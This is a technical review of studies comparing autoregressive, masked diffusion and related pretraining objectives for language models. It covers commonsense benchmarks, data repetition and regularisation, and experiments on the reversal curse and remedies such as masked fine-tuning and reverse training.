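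Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Autoregressive Diffusion Language Model*, trained four 1-billion-parameter models on the same 300 billion tokens of web text. One was autoregressive, one used masked diffusion, and one used block diffusion, the block-by-block hybrid of the two used in most recent large diffusion models. The fourth, their own design called CARD, has left-to-right attention and predicts every token, but some of the preceding tokens are masked. They tested the models zero-shot on PIQA and included three to seven solved examples in the prompts for the other benchmarks.

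| Model | Relative training time | CommonsenseQA | HellaSwag | PIQA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 1.0 | 52.7 | 61.3 | 76.0 | 56.0 |
| Masked diffusion | 1.5 | 36.5 | 48.3 | 59.6 | 54.5 |
| Block diffusion | 3.0 | 44.1 | 42.5 | 59.8 | 51.4 |
| CARD | 1.0 | 48.7 | 53.3 | 71.7 | 53.3 |

The autoregressive model scores highest on all four tests, beating masked diffusion by 13 to 16 points on three of them. These gaps are much larger than those between LLaDA and autoregressive models, possibly because Ruan and colleagues' models are smaller and had less training.

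CARD, which makes a prediction at every position, recovers much of the difference, beating masked diffusion by 12 points on both CommonsenseQA and PIQA. This fits the loss-exposure argument better than the results after multitask fine-tuning do. However, CARD also differs from masked diffusion in its attention mask and in how it weights predictions, and its left-to-right design may make it easier to score on these tests.

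Wang, He and colleagues trained about 1,700 models to measure how much more computation diffusion models need to predict held-out text as well as an autoregressive model does. Masked diffusion needed 17.8 times as much when they scored it with the usual upper bound on its loss, and 12.8 times as much when they scored the same models exactly, in the order in which the models would fill in a text.

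The computation required fell further as the models became more like autoregressive ones. With a more efficient architecture, block diffusion needed 7.8 times as much computation as an autoregressive model to predict text equally well with blocks of 32 tokens, and 3.0 times as much with blocks of four. These ratios are for predicting text in general, not for commonsense, although models that predicted text better also scored better on tests. They apply to training on fresh text, since diffusion models gain more than autoregressive ones from repeated text.

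### Why autoregressive pretraining became standard

According to *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), nearly all language models in commercial use are autoregressive. One reason is training efficiency, which may affect how much everyday knowledge a model acquires on a given training budget. Several other reasons are unrelated to commonsense.

Tay argues that developers lost interest in large BERT-style models mainly because they wanted a single model for all tasks, and less because of any failure of masking. BERT needs a separate output layer for each kind of task, and it cannot easily write an answer of unknown length. A GPT-style model can take any task as text and write the answer as text. Masked training continued in models such as T5, which write out the missing text from left to right.

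Speed has been another practical reason to favour the autoregressive objective. When a left-to-right model adds a word, the vectors for the earlier words stay the same, so software can store and reuse earlier calculations, which is called caching. With bidirectional attention, each new word can change every earlier vector, so the model has to recalculate them. Block diffusion restores caching between blocks and can produce several tokens at once. Wang, He and colleagues cite diffusion models that generate text about 2.5 times as fast as autoregressive models of similar accuracy, so speed no longer clearly favours the autoregressive objective.

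Tay also suggests that bidirectional attention matters less in larger models, but describes the evidence as mostly anecdotal. Fine-tuning results from Artetxe and colleagues, which cover models up to 6.7 billion parameters, do not support the suggestion. The BERT-style model led the GPT-style one by 0.8 points at the smallest size and 2.4 at the largest.

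## Experiments that vary the amount of data and training

RoBERTa large's 7.5-point lead over BERT large on CATs could come from extra text, longer training or other changes to its training. The RoBERTa paper measured the effect of the extra text separately and found that it was small on the paper's own tests.

### RoBERTa's gain over BERT, step by step

Liu and colleagues kept BERT large's architecture and changed the training in stages. They first used a new training recipe on the same books and Wikipedia articles, then added additional text, and finally trained for longer. BERT processed 256 million sequences over a million steps, in batches of 256. RoBERTa processed roughly 820 million in its first 100,000 steps, in batches of about 8,000.

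| Model | Text | Sequences, relative to BERT | MNLI | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 13GB | 1 | 86.6 | 81.8 | 93.7 |
| RoBERTa, new recipe | 16GB | 3.2 | 89.0 | 87.3 | 95.3 |
| RoBERTa, more text | 160GB | 3.2 | 89.3 | 87.7 | 95.6 |
| RoBERTa, three times the steps | 160GB | 9.6 | 90.0 | 88.7 | 96.1 |
| RoBERTa, five times the steps | 160GB | 16 | 90.2 | 89.4 | 96.4 |

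RoBERTa was trained on ten times as much text, but the added text explains only a small part of its improvement. Of the 3.6 points gained on MNLI, 2.4 came from the new recipe, 0.9 from longer training, and 0.3 from the added text. On SQuAD 2.0, the added text contributed 0.4 of the 7.6 points gained.

Longer training probably explains part of the recipe's gain too, since that step already includes 3.2 times as many sequences as BERT's training. The gap in tokens is even wider, because BERT used shorter sequences for the first 90% of its updates. When Liu and colleagues tested the other changes one at a time on a base-size model, none changed the MNLI score by as much as a point. Choosing new hidden tokens on every pass lowered the score from 84.3 to 84.0. Dropping next-sentence prediction and filling each input with continuous text raised it from 84.0 to 84.7. Batches of 2,000 sequences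 gave 85.2, compared with 84.7 for BERT's batches of 256, but batches of 8,000 gave 84.6.

The small effect of the extra text also means that repetition did little harm. BERT made about 40 passes over its training text. By the same count, RoBERTa made about 130 passes over the books and Wikipedia in its first run and about 13 over the larger collection in its second. The two runs' MNLI scores differ by only 0.3 points.

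The order of the experiments may understate the value of the added text. Liu and colleagues did not train on the smaller collection for 500,000 steps, and a model trained only on it might have stopped improving earlier. They also point out that they increased the size and diversity of the text together, so even the 0.3 points do not measure the effect of size alone.

None of the tests in this breakdown measures commonsense. MNLI scores depend on skill with language as well as knowledge. If everyday knowledge takes more text to learn than grammar does, the extra text could account for a larger share of the 7.5 points on CATs.

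### Learning curves for grammar and everyday knowledge

*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2021) measured how different abilities grow with the amount of pretraining text. It tested 12 models with RoBERTa's design, pretrained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words of Wikipedia and self-published books. It also tested the released RoBERTa base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words, and used three untrained networks as a baseline.

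For each test, they fitted a curve to the scores:

$$P(n) = P_\infty - (P_\infty - P_0)\,e^{-\alpha n^{\beta}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of words, $P_0$ is the score without pretraining, and $P_\infty$ is the level at which the curve flattens. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how early and how steeply the curve rises. A model has made 90% of the possible improvement when the exponential term has fallen to 0.1.

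| Ability | Test | When scores improve |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | small classifiers trained on the model's vectors | 90% of the gain by about 10 million words |
| Grammatical judgement | BLiMP | mostly between 1 million and 100 million words |
| Facts and commonsense | LAMA, over 50,000 statements with a blank | fastest after 100 million words |
| Pronouns in Winograd sentences | small classifiers trained on the model's vectors | mainly between 1 billion and 30 billion words |
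| Language-understanding tasks | fine-tuning on five SuperGLUE tests | fastest after 1 billion words on most tests |

A model trained on 100 million words comes within nine points of human accuracy on BLiMP, a test of grammar, and 300 times more text adds only six points. Models learn everyday knowledge later. The LAMA questions that test it most directly come from ConceptNet, a database of commonsense facts. RoBERTa's first-guess accuracy on these questions rises steeply as its training data grows beyond 100 million words, with a gain of more than five percentage points between 1 billion and 30 billion words.

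A likely reason is that text contains fewer examples of commonsense facts than of grammar. In a 2020 preprint of the same study, Zhang and colleagues note that many sentences contain several examples of agreement between words, such as a singular noun with a singular verb. Few sentences mention a glass shattering, so a model needs far more text to encounter as many examples. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that people learn much of their common sense from experience outside language, which a text-only model lacks.

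The evidence is weakest for the largest collection. The models trained on up to 1 billion words all used the same mix of text, but RoBERTa base was also trained on news, web pages and Stories, which was chosen to resemble Winograd schemas. Its training schedule was different too. The late rise on Winograd sentences could therefore be due to the kind of text or the length of training. Zhang and colleagues add that this test is small and noisy. The rise on ConceptNet is more convincing because it begins among the models trained on the same mix.

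### Distinct text and repeated passes

Models given more text are usually also trained for longer, so learning curves can fail to separate the effects of the two. Google trained its masked model, T5, on a fixed total of 34 billion tokens and varied how many were distinct. Zhang and colleagues report that, after fine-tuning, training on about 500 million distinct tokens, repeated nearly 70 times, gave similar results to training on 34 billion distinct tokens. In the preprint, they infer that the number of distinct tokens may matter less than the number of training steps, "within reasonable limits". The amount of text may have had a larger effect on their own models because they stopped training once performance on held-out text no longer improved. T5 also had about twice as many parameters as their largest model.

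Abilities appear in a similar order as training continues. Zhang and colleagues cite another team that tested RoBERTa after different numbers of training steps. The model acquired linguistic abilities fastest, learned world knowledge and commonsense more slowly, and never reliably acquired reasoning.

In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of distinct training text while keeping the total number of training tokens fixed. They trained autoregressive and masked diffusion models with 1 billion parameters on 96 billion tokens each, counting repeats, from collections of 0.5 billion to 96 billion distinct tokens. Throughout training, they tracked scores on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a commonsense test.

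Training the autoregressive models on ten passes over 10 billion tokens, instead of 96 billion distinct tokens, harmed them only mildly. Smaller collections harmed them much more. The diffusion models lost little even with 0.5 billion tokens repeated 192 times. How much a model gains from additional distinct text therefore depends on its objective, at least with ordinary training settings.

### When masked diffusion overtakes autoregressive training

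Prabhudesai and colleagues studied this interaction with 100 autoregressive and 100 masked diffusion models, ranging from 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters. They trained the models on 25, 50 or 100 million tokens of English web text, with up to 800 passes over the text. The architecture and text were the same for both objectives.

Autoregressive models did better at first, but diffusion models overtook them after many passes over the same text. With 100 million tokens, a single pass, and the model size recommended for that amount of text, the loss on held-out text was 7.07 for the autoregressive model and 10.65 for the diffusion model. The best autoregressive model reached 3.71 after 50 passes, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. The diffusion figure is an upper bound, so the model's true loss may be lower, but training it took about 29 times as much computation.

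More than 50 passes over the training data made the autoregressive models overfit, meaning they memorised the text and got worse at predicting new text. The diffusion models were still improving when training ended.

To put a value on repetition, Prabhudesai and colleagues used a formula from earlier work on autoregressive models. It converts $E$ passes over $U$ distinct tokens into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

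$$D' = U + U R\left(1 - e^{-(E-1)/R}\right).$$

The constant $R$ determines how slowly repeated text loses its value. They estimated it at about 31 for autoregressive training and about 494 for diffusion. For 100 passes over 100 million tokens, the formula gives

$$D'_{\text{AR}} \approx 3.1 \text{ billion}, \qquad D'_{\text{diffusion}} \approx 9.1 \text{ billion}.$$

The model processes 10 billion tokens in either case, so repetition reduces their value by only about a tenth for the diffusion model and by more than two-thirds for the autoregressive model. The formula fits the diffusion results well, with an $R^2$ of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit, but the $R^2$ for autoregressive models is only 0.76. One likely reason is that under this formula another pass over the data can be worthless but never harmful, whereas overfitting makes a model worse.

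They also estimated how much computation diffusion needs to catch up:

$$C_{\text{crit}} \propto U^{2.174}.$$

For 100 million tokens of distinct text, the crossover comes at about $5 \times 10^{19}$ arithmetic operations. Doubling the amount of distinct text multiplies the computation needed to reach the crossover by about 4.5. On fresh text, autoregressive training keeps the large computational advantage that Wang and colleagues measured.

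In a small comparison from March 2026, *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, the autoregressive model began to overfit while the diffusion model was still improving. Both were trained on 50 million tokens of TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The autoregressive model's held-out loss fell to 1.589 at step 14,000, after fewer than five passes over the data, then rose to 1.622 by step 20,000. Over the same steps, the diffusion model's loss fell from 3.491 to 3.412. The experiment used a single random seed, and the diffusion model had 163 million parameters while the autoregressive model had 124 million. The two losses measure different tasks, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

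### Commonsense scores on limited text

Prabhudesai and colleagues ran the best models on several standard tests, including COPA, in which a model must choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event. They also trained a pair of models on 500 million tokens. The diffusion model in this pair had 2.3 billion parameters and made 130 passes over the data.

| Test | Guessing | Autoregressive, 100M tokens | Diffusion, 100M tokens | Autoregressive, 500M tokens | Diffusion, 500M tokens |
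|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25 | 27.4 | 30.2 | 32.3 | 35.3 |
| PIQA | 50 | 60.9 | 60.7 | 65.7 | 65.6 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 48.9 | 51.0 | 50.6 | 51.5 |
| COPA | 50 | 56.3 | 59.0 | 67.0 | 64.8 |

The results on these four tests are more mixed than the paper's description of diffusion as consistently better. The diffusion model scores about three points higher on HellaSwag with either amount of text, far more than chance variation would explain. There is no difference on PIQA, the better model on COPA depends on the amount of text, and all the WinoGrande scores are close to what guessing would give. The diffusion model's clearest gains are outside commonsense, as on the science questions in SciQ, where it leads by about 11 points with either amount of text.

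Adding text improved scores more consistently than changing the objective. HellaSwag and PIQA scores rose by about five points for both kinds of model when the training text grew from 100 million to 500 million tokens. Model size and training length also changed, so the extra text may not account for the whole gain. Changing the objective added only three points on HellaSwag and none on PIQA, despite using far more computation.

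Ni and colleagues found the same kind of crossover in larger models. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion distinct tokens performed about as well as an autoregressive model trained on 1.5 billion. With 1 billion distinct tokens, even their smallest diffusion model, which had 1 billion parameters, outperformed autoregressive models with up to 8 billion parameters, because the larger autoregressive models overfitted sooner. More or better text delayed the crossover.

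One of their diffusion models reached about 56% on HellaSwag after 480 passes over 1 billion tokens. Ruan and colleagues' autoregressive model of the same size, trained on 300 billion tokens, scored 61.3%. The test settings differ, but the comparison gives a rough idea of how much a model can learn from a small dataset.

### Why random masking helps with repeated text

An autoregressive model trains on the same prediction tasks on every pass through a text, so after enough passes it can memorise the answers. Masked diffusion hides different tokens on each pass, which makes whole sentences harder to memorise, much as cropping and flipping pictures keeps an image classifier from memorising them.

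Prabhudesai and colleagues tested this explanation by training some autoregressive models on up to 16 token orders, including the normal left-to-right order. They made the other orders by adding random noise to the token positions, so some stayed close to left to right while others were thoroughly shuffled. At test time, every model read from left to right.

Held-out loss improved with each increase in the number of token orders. With 16 orders, an autoregressive model trained for 100 passes came close to the diffusion model, even though the network was not given the position it had to predict next. XLNet's query vectors supply that information.

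They also tried adding variety by hiding some input tokens from an autoregressive model, and by randomly switching off part of the calculation in its attention layers during training (dropout). Neither lowered the held-out loss, so they concluded that the variety of orders was what mattered.

In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion. They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. One model predicted the next token from left to right, but with random input tokens hidden, as in masked diffusion. Its held-out loss and test scores were nearly identical to those of the full diffusion model. On this evidence, hiding parts of the input is enough to match the diffusion model, without bidirectional attention or a random prediction order.

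The two teams used different model sizes, amounts of text and ways of hiding tokens, and it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement. Both results fit the idea that changing the task between passes prevents memorisation.

### Whether equal regularisation removes the gap

If masking helps by preventing memorisation, other methods with the same effect should help autoregressive models too. The general name for such methods is regularisation. Weight decay is a common one, and it shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step:

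$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(\nabla L + \lambda\theta).$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. Memorising particular passages tends to require large parameters, which a high $\lambda$ discourages. The usual value of $\lambda$ is 0.1, which Prabhudesai and colleagues used for both objectives. Developers settled on this value when they trained most models for only one or a few passes over the text.

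In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with much stronger weight decay. They trained models with 257 million parameters on 100 million distinct tokens of web text. The table gives the loss on held-out text.

| Weight decay | Autoregressive | Masked diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Much stronger | 3.42 | 3.48 |

With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model's loss is 0.28 lower than the autoregressive model's, in line with the earlier studies. Stronger weight decay improves both models and leaves them about level. The autoregressive model's loss is then 0.06 lower, but the diffusion loss is an upper bound, so its true value may be lower. Xu and colleagues tuned the decay for autoregressive training and reused it for diffusion, which may have put the diffusion model at a disadvantage. They found similar results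 at 140 and 664 million parameters, and attribute most of the previously reported gap to weak regularisation of the autoregressive models.

This also offers another reading of the TinyStories curves, since both models there had a weight decay of only 0.01.

Gao and colleagues provide the corresponding evidence on commonsense.

| Model | HellaSwag | PIQA | Social IQa | WinoGrande | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
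| Autoregressive | 39.8 | 66.1 | 39.3 | 51.8 | 49.2 |
| Autoregressive with hidden input tokens | 41.2 | 67.1 | 38.8 | 51.8 | 49.7 |
| Masked diffusion | 41.2 | 68.1 | 38.8 | 50.5 | 49.7 |
| Autoregressive, weight decay 0.5 | 43.6 | 68.3 | 40.6 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| Autoregressive, dropout 0.1 | 43.6 | 69.3 | 40.5 | 53.8 | 51.8 |

Masked diffusion beats the plain autoregressive model on HellaSwag and PIQA, but both regularised autoregressive models beat diffusion on all four tests. Dropout, applied here outside the attention layers, adds 2.5 points to the average, while switching to diffusion adds less than half a point. An autoregressive model can therefore beat this diffusion model without masking. The table does not include a diffusion model with the same extra regularisation, so it does not show which objective would do better if both had the best settings.

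Ni and colleagues partly disagree. They found that dropout and input noise help autoregressive models on limited text but do not close the gap. They also argue that their training settings favoured autoregressive models, because developers had originally tuned those settings for that objective. Xu and colleagues used a different remedy, strong weight decay, which may explain part of the disagreement.

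### What masking adds to a well-regularised model

Xu and colleagues also asked whether masking has any benefit left once weight decay is strong. They trained autoregressive models on each text twice per step, once intact and once with random tokens hidden, and added the two losses:

$$L = L_{\text{next}}(x) + \lambda\,L_{\text{next}}(\tilde{x}).$$

Here $x$ is the intact text, $\tilde{x}$ is the version with hidden tokens, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the second loss. The model still predicts only from left to right. The extra loss helped at every size, with gains ranging from 0.006 at 72 million parameters to 0.03 at 1.4 billion. Xu and colleagues estimate that adding it helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text, though it requires more computation per step.

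This remaining benefit does not extend to the commonsense tests. With masking, the 1.4-billion-parameter model's score went from 28.3% to 28.6% on HellaSwag and from 60.0% to 59.9% on PIQA, both changes within the margin of error. The largest gain was ten points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but the model without masking had scored 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Masking helped most with tokens that followed unusual text, such as rare names, mixed scripts or web code. The tokens themselves were often common words or punctuation marks. These examples suggest that masking improved the handling of messy text, which has little to do with commonsense knowledge.

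Regularisation cannot replace new text indefinitely. Xu and colleagues used their autoregressive results to estimate the loss an infinitely large, well-regularised model would reach with a given amount of distinct text. In their formula, each doubling of the text lowers the part of the loss above a fixed minimum by about 8%. The largest collection in these experiments had only 400 million tokens, so the formula may not hold for the trillions used to train current models.

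### Repetition in the older comparisons

BERT was trained on heavily repeated text, with 40 passes over its corpus. The left-to-right model in Devlin and colleagues' ablation used the same text and training settings, so some of the masked model's advantage over it could come from being less harmed by repetition. However, BERT used dropout of 0.1, which should have limited overfitting.

Repeating training data is unlikely to be the main reason masked models do better after fine-tuning. The Ettin models were trained on up to 2 trillion tokens, where heavy repetition is improbable, and the masked ones still scored about two to four points higher on MNLI than the causal ones.

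## Experiments that teach models chosen facts

Some researchers invent facts, train a model on them in one wording, and then ask about them in another. Because the facts are fictional, the model cannot have learned them anywhere else. Experiments on data size control how much text a model trains on, but not which facts the text contains or how they are worded.

### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 with the autoregressive objective on facts about imaginary celebrities, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". The training text included 30 facts that put the name first and 30 that put the description first, with 30 paraphrases of each in the same order. Another 30 facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible. They then tested the model with new wordings.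 The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers from the largest GPT-3.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The first row has the lower score in the trained order partly because descriptions are harder to reproduce exactly than names. In the reverse order, the model did no better than picking names at random.

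The training did not even make the correct name more likely than a random one. In 12 runs across four model sizes, Berglund and colleagues found no significant difference between the two names' log-probabilities, and in 11 of the runs the random name scored slightly higher. A larger dataset and other training settings did not help. Models can easily reverse a fact stated in the prompt, so the failure concerns facts they have to recall from their parameters.

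As in the glass and ball example, a tester could still find the composer by scoring the sentence in its trained order with each of the 30 names. The model fails when it has to produce the name after the title. Berglund and colleagues' brief explanation is that training on the original sentence makes the title more likely after the name, but the loss doesn't reward making the name more likely after the title.

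GPT-4 showed a similar pattern on real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. This evidence is more tentative, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text.

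### Changing only the objective

If the training signal causes the reversal curse, an objective that predicts names from descriptions should remove it. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* using GLM, a model that supports both next-token prediction and blank infilling. Blank infilling hides a stretch of text and has the model write it out from left to right using the words on both sides. They fine-tuned GLM on Berglund and colleagues' data and tested it on the facts that put the name first.

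They also adapted masked training to Llama, an autoregressive model. During fine-tuning, they hid 15% of the tokens and let the model attend in both directions, but kept next-token prediction for half of the steps.

| Model | Fine-tuning objective | Same order | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 2B | autoregressive | 69.3 | 0.0 |
| GLM 2B | blank infilling | 72.0 | 88.0 |
| GLM 10B | autoregressive | 72.0 | 0.0 |
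| GLM 10B | blank infilling | 63.3 | 74.0 |
| Llama 7B | autoregressive | 67.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 7B | adapted masked training | 69.7 | 68.3 |
| Llama 13B | autoregressive | 58.7 | 0.0 |
| Llama 13B | adapted masked training | 66.0 | 71.7 |

These comparisons are unusually clean because each pair shares the same starting model and the same facts. Performance in reverse depended on the objective used when the model learned the fact, rather than the one used in pretraining. GLM had been pretrained with blank infilling but scored zero in reverse after autoregressive fine-tuning, while Llama reached about 70% despite having only autoregressive pretraining.

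However, the remedy worked in only one direction. When models were trained on sentences with the description first and then had to give the description from the name, every method scored below 2%. The length of the descriptions cannot fully explain this, since the same models could often reproduce them after training on sentences with the name first. Lv and colleagues found that masked training made the right description more likely, but seldom likely enough for the model to produce it. They suggest that this is because a name can have many true descriptions, while a description usually fits only one name.

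The benefit of masked training was also much smaller for reasoning. Lv and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 7B on school mathematics problems, then tested it on problems where the final answer is given and one of the original quantities has to be found. Masked training raised accuracy from 5.3% to 6.5%.

### Fixed and random masking rates

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, argue that the reversal curse is one case of a broader problem. A model trained to predict a text in one factorization order may do badly in another, even though the chain rule says that all orders should give the same probability. On this account, BERT's objective is not enough, because hiding 15% of the tokens rarely hides a whole name. If a name has three tokens, BERT's training hides all of them with probability

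$$0.15^3 \approx 0.003.$$

Most of the time, the model can use one part of the name to predict another. With a masking rate drawn at random between 0 and 1, as in masked diffusion, the probability is

$$\int_0^1 r^3\,dr = \frac{1}{4}.$$

This somewhat overstates the benefit, because the high rates that hide the whole name also tend to hide much of the description.

Kitouni and colleagues compared the objectives on artificial key-value pairs, biographies of 10,000 fictional people, and real Wikipedia passages. For the biographies, the reverse question gives a birth date and asks for the full name. Each cell gives accuracy in the trained order, then in reverse.

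| Objective | Artificial pairs | Biographies | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 14 / 4.3 |
| Autoregressive, also on text reversed token by token | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | – |
| Masked, fixed rate | 21 / 22 | 8 / 8 | 3.4 / 2.7 |
| Masked, random rate | 100 / 100 | 100 / 68 | 11 / 7.9 |
| Permutation | 100 / 100 | 100 / 72 | – |

The fixed-rate model has trouble producing answers of several tokens. It does equally badly in both directions, so this is not really a reversal curse. The random-rate and permutation models do about equally well, as the theory predicts, because their losses are the same on average.

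XLNet should fall somewhere in between, because it predicts only the last part of each order. Kitouni and colleagues expect this to limit how well XLNet stores knowledge, but they did not test the model, and its targets are runs of up to five neighbouring tokens, which would cover many names.

The advantage of random masking is much smaller on Wikipedia, where the random-rate model scores 3.6 points higher than the autoregressive one in reverse but 3 points lower in the trained order. Models trained with random masking also learn slowly. On the biographies, accuracy in reverse was still rising after 20,000 steps, long after the model had mastered the forward questions. The small models in the Wikipedia experiment made 1,500 passes over the data, far more than any large model makes over its training text.

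### Which words the model has to predict

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) isolate the part of the training signal that matters for recalling a fact in reverse. They describe each fact as a source, a relation and a target. In "femp are more dangerous than glon", the source is "femp" and the target is "glon". They trained models on most facts in both directions but on some only from source to target, then tested whether the models could name the source when given the target.

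The experiments used three kinds of training from earlier research: next-token prediction, masked training and masked fine-tuning. Masked fine-tuning, taken from Pan and colleagues (2025), works with an autoregressive model. Each training example contains the sentence twice, first with some tokens hidden and then in full, and the loss covers only the full copy. For example, the model might be given "___ are more dangerous than glon" and be trained to produce "femp are more dangerous than glon". It still predicts from left to right, but "glon" now appears before the "femp" it has to predict.

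The table gives the percentage of correct reverse answers. Next-token prediction alone scored close to zero.

| Dataset | Masked training | Masked fine-tuning | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal: 1,000 artificial entities, 20 relations | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense words, such as "femp" and "glon" | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Berglund and colleagues' celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

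The most informative runs are in the last column, where Coda-Forno and colleagues still hid relations and targets but never the source. The masked model had bidirectional attention and could see both entities, yet it answered no reverse questions correctly. To answer them, the model therefore has to be trained to predict the source from the target.

In the other two columns, masked training and masked fine-tuning score almost the same on Simple Reversal, where both models started from scratch. For nonsense words and celebrities, masked training used BERT large, with 340 million parameters, while masked fine-tuning used Google's Gemma 3, with 4 billion. The gaps of 43.5 and 41.4 points on those datasets could come from the base models or their earlier training, so they do not show that masked training is better. The fall to zero does not depend on this comparison, because it occurs within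 each dataset when only the hidden tokens change.

BERT large's 86.4% also seems to conflict with the poor results for fixed-rate masking in Kitouni and colleagues' experiments. Coda-Forno and colleagues used BERT's usual rate of 15%, but they started from a pretrained model and trained it for 100,000 steps. With that many steps on a small dataset, even a rare combination of hidden tokens comes up repeatedly. The two results suggest that fixed-rate masking can teach a reversal, but not reliably.

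In further tests on Simple Reversal, hiding the source was nearly sufficient for masked fine-tuning, but the masked model succeeded consistently only when training hid both the source and the target. In another test, Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid the target during training, then asked the masked model to complete the original sentence. It scored zero, although the target appeared in every training example. A masked model can therefore use a word as context thousands of times without learning to produce it.

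### Whether the two directions share a memory

A model that answers in both directions might store a fact once and read it either way, or it might store two separate associations, one from source to target and one from target to source. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked in the networks' internal vectors for evidence of a shared memory.

They first measured the distance between the vector the model uses to predict the target and the one it uses to predict the source. They reasoned that these vectors should be close if both directions used the same stored fact. As a control, they compared the masked model's vectors for the same fact with the answer hidden and with it visible. The vectors for the two directions stayed far apart with both methods, while the control distance was small by comparison.

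This result is fairly weak evidence for separate storage. The vectors come from the positions where the network is about to give its answer, and the two answers are different words. The vectors could differ for that reason alone, even if the network used the same stored fact to produce both answers.

The second test allowed for this by asking whether the difference between the two vectors follows a regular pattern. Word vectors often have such patterns: subtracting "man" from "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "queen". For each fact, Coda-Forno and colleagues calculated

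$$\Delta_{\text{reverse}} = v(\text{fact}) - v(\text{its reverse}), \qquad \Delta_{\text{other}} = v(\text{fact}) - v(\text{another fact}).$$

They then trained a simple linear classifier to tell the two kinds of difference apart. If the network used one operation to reverse any fact, the classifier should detect that operation. With masked fine-tuning, the classifier could not distinguish reversals from comparisons with unrelated facts. With masked training, it mainly confused reversals with comparisons between facts about the same source.

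The tests support separate entries but do not prove them, because a linear classifier would miss a more complicated reversal operation. The results also conflict on how the methods organise knowledge. Facts about the same source cluster more strongly under masked fine-tuning in the distance test, but under masked training in the classifier test.

However, the models had learned more than an association between two words. When the roles were swapped in the prompt "glon are more dangerous than ___", they never produced "femp". This check is stricter than those in many commonsense tests and resembles the dual items in CATs.

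### Remedies that keep left-to-right prediction

Masked fine-tuning shows that an autoregressive model can learn a reversal without bidirectional attention. Changing the training text can be enough. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once in normal order and once reversed.

Accuracy depends heavily on which units of text are reversed. Reversing "Uriah Hawthorne composed Abyssal Melodies" word by word gives "Melodies Abyssal composed Hawthorne Uriah", which teaches the model to produce the name backwards. In an artificial task, word-by-word reversal gave 95.8% accuracy for two-word names but 2.0% for five-word names. Reversing the text while keeping the words within each name in order gave 100% for both. Cutting the text into random chunks and reversing the order of the chunks worked just as well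 if the chunks could be as long as the names.

Golovneva and colleagues used random chunks to fine-tune a model with 7 billion parameters on Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, and its accuracy in the reverse direction rose from 0% to 99%. It also reached 70% when the training sentence put the description first, the case in which masked training had failed for Lv and colleagues.

Training on reversed text can teach a model false claims, because many relations hold in only one direction. If reversal keeps the names intact, "Alice likes Bob" becomes "Bob likes Alice". Kitouni and colleagues found that a model trained on such text drew the wrong conclusion in 44% of cases. Adding a marker around the reversed text reduced the error rate to zero.

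Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, tried to teach a model to reverse facts without including the reversed facts in the training text. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 100 invented couples. The training text contained facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob". It also contained statements like "the wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "the name of Bob is Bob", which seem to add no information. The fine-tuned model correctly answered about half of the questions of the form "who is Bob's wife?".

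They prove that this works in a one-layer transformer with some simplifying assumptions. A matrix for a single couple conveys the idea. The columns stand for the inputs Alice and Bob, the rows for the outputs Alice and Bob, and $x$ for the missing link from Bob to Alice:

$$M_{\text{fact only}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & x \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{\text{with bridge}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

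In their setting, training favours a matrix with a small nuclear norm, a measure of size that tends to be lower for simple, repetitive patterns. The first matrix has norm $1 + |x|$, which is smallest when $x = 0$, so no reverse link forms. The second has norm $\sqrt{4 + (1-x)^2}$ for $x$ up to 1, and its norm is smallest when $x = 1$. The empty statements fill in the diagonal, which makes the reverse link part of the simplest pattern.

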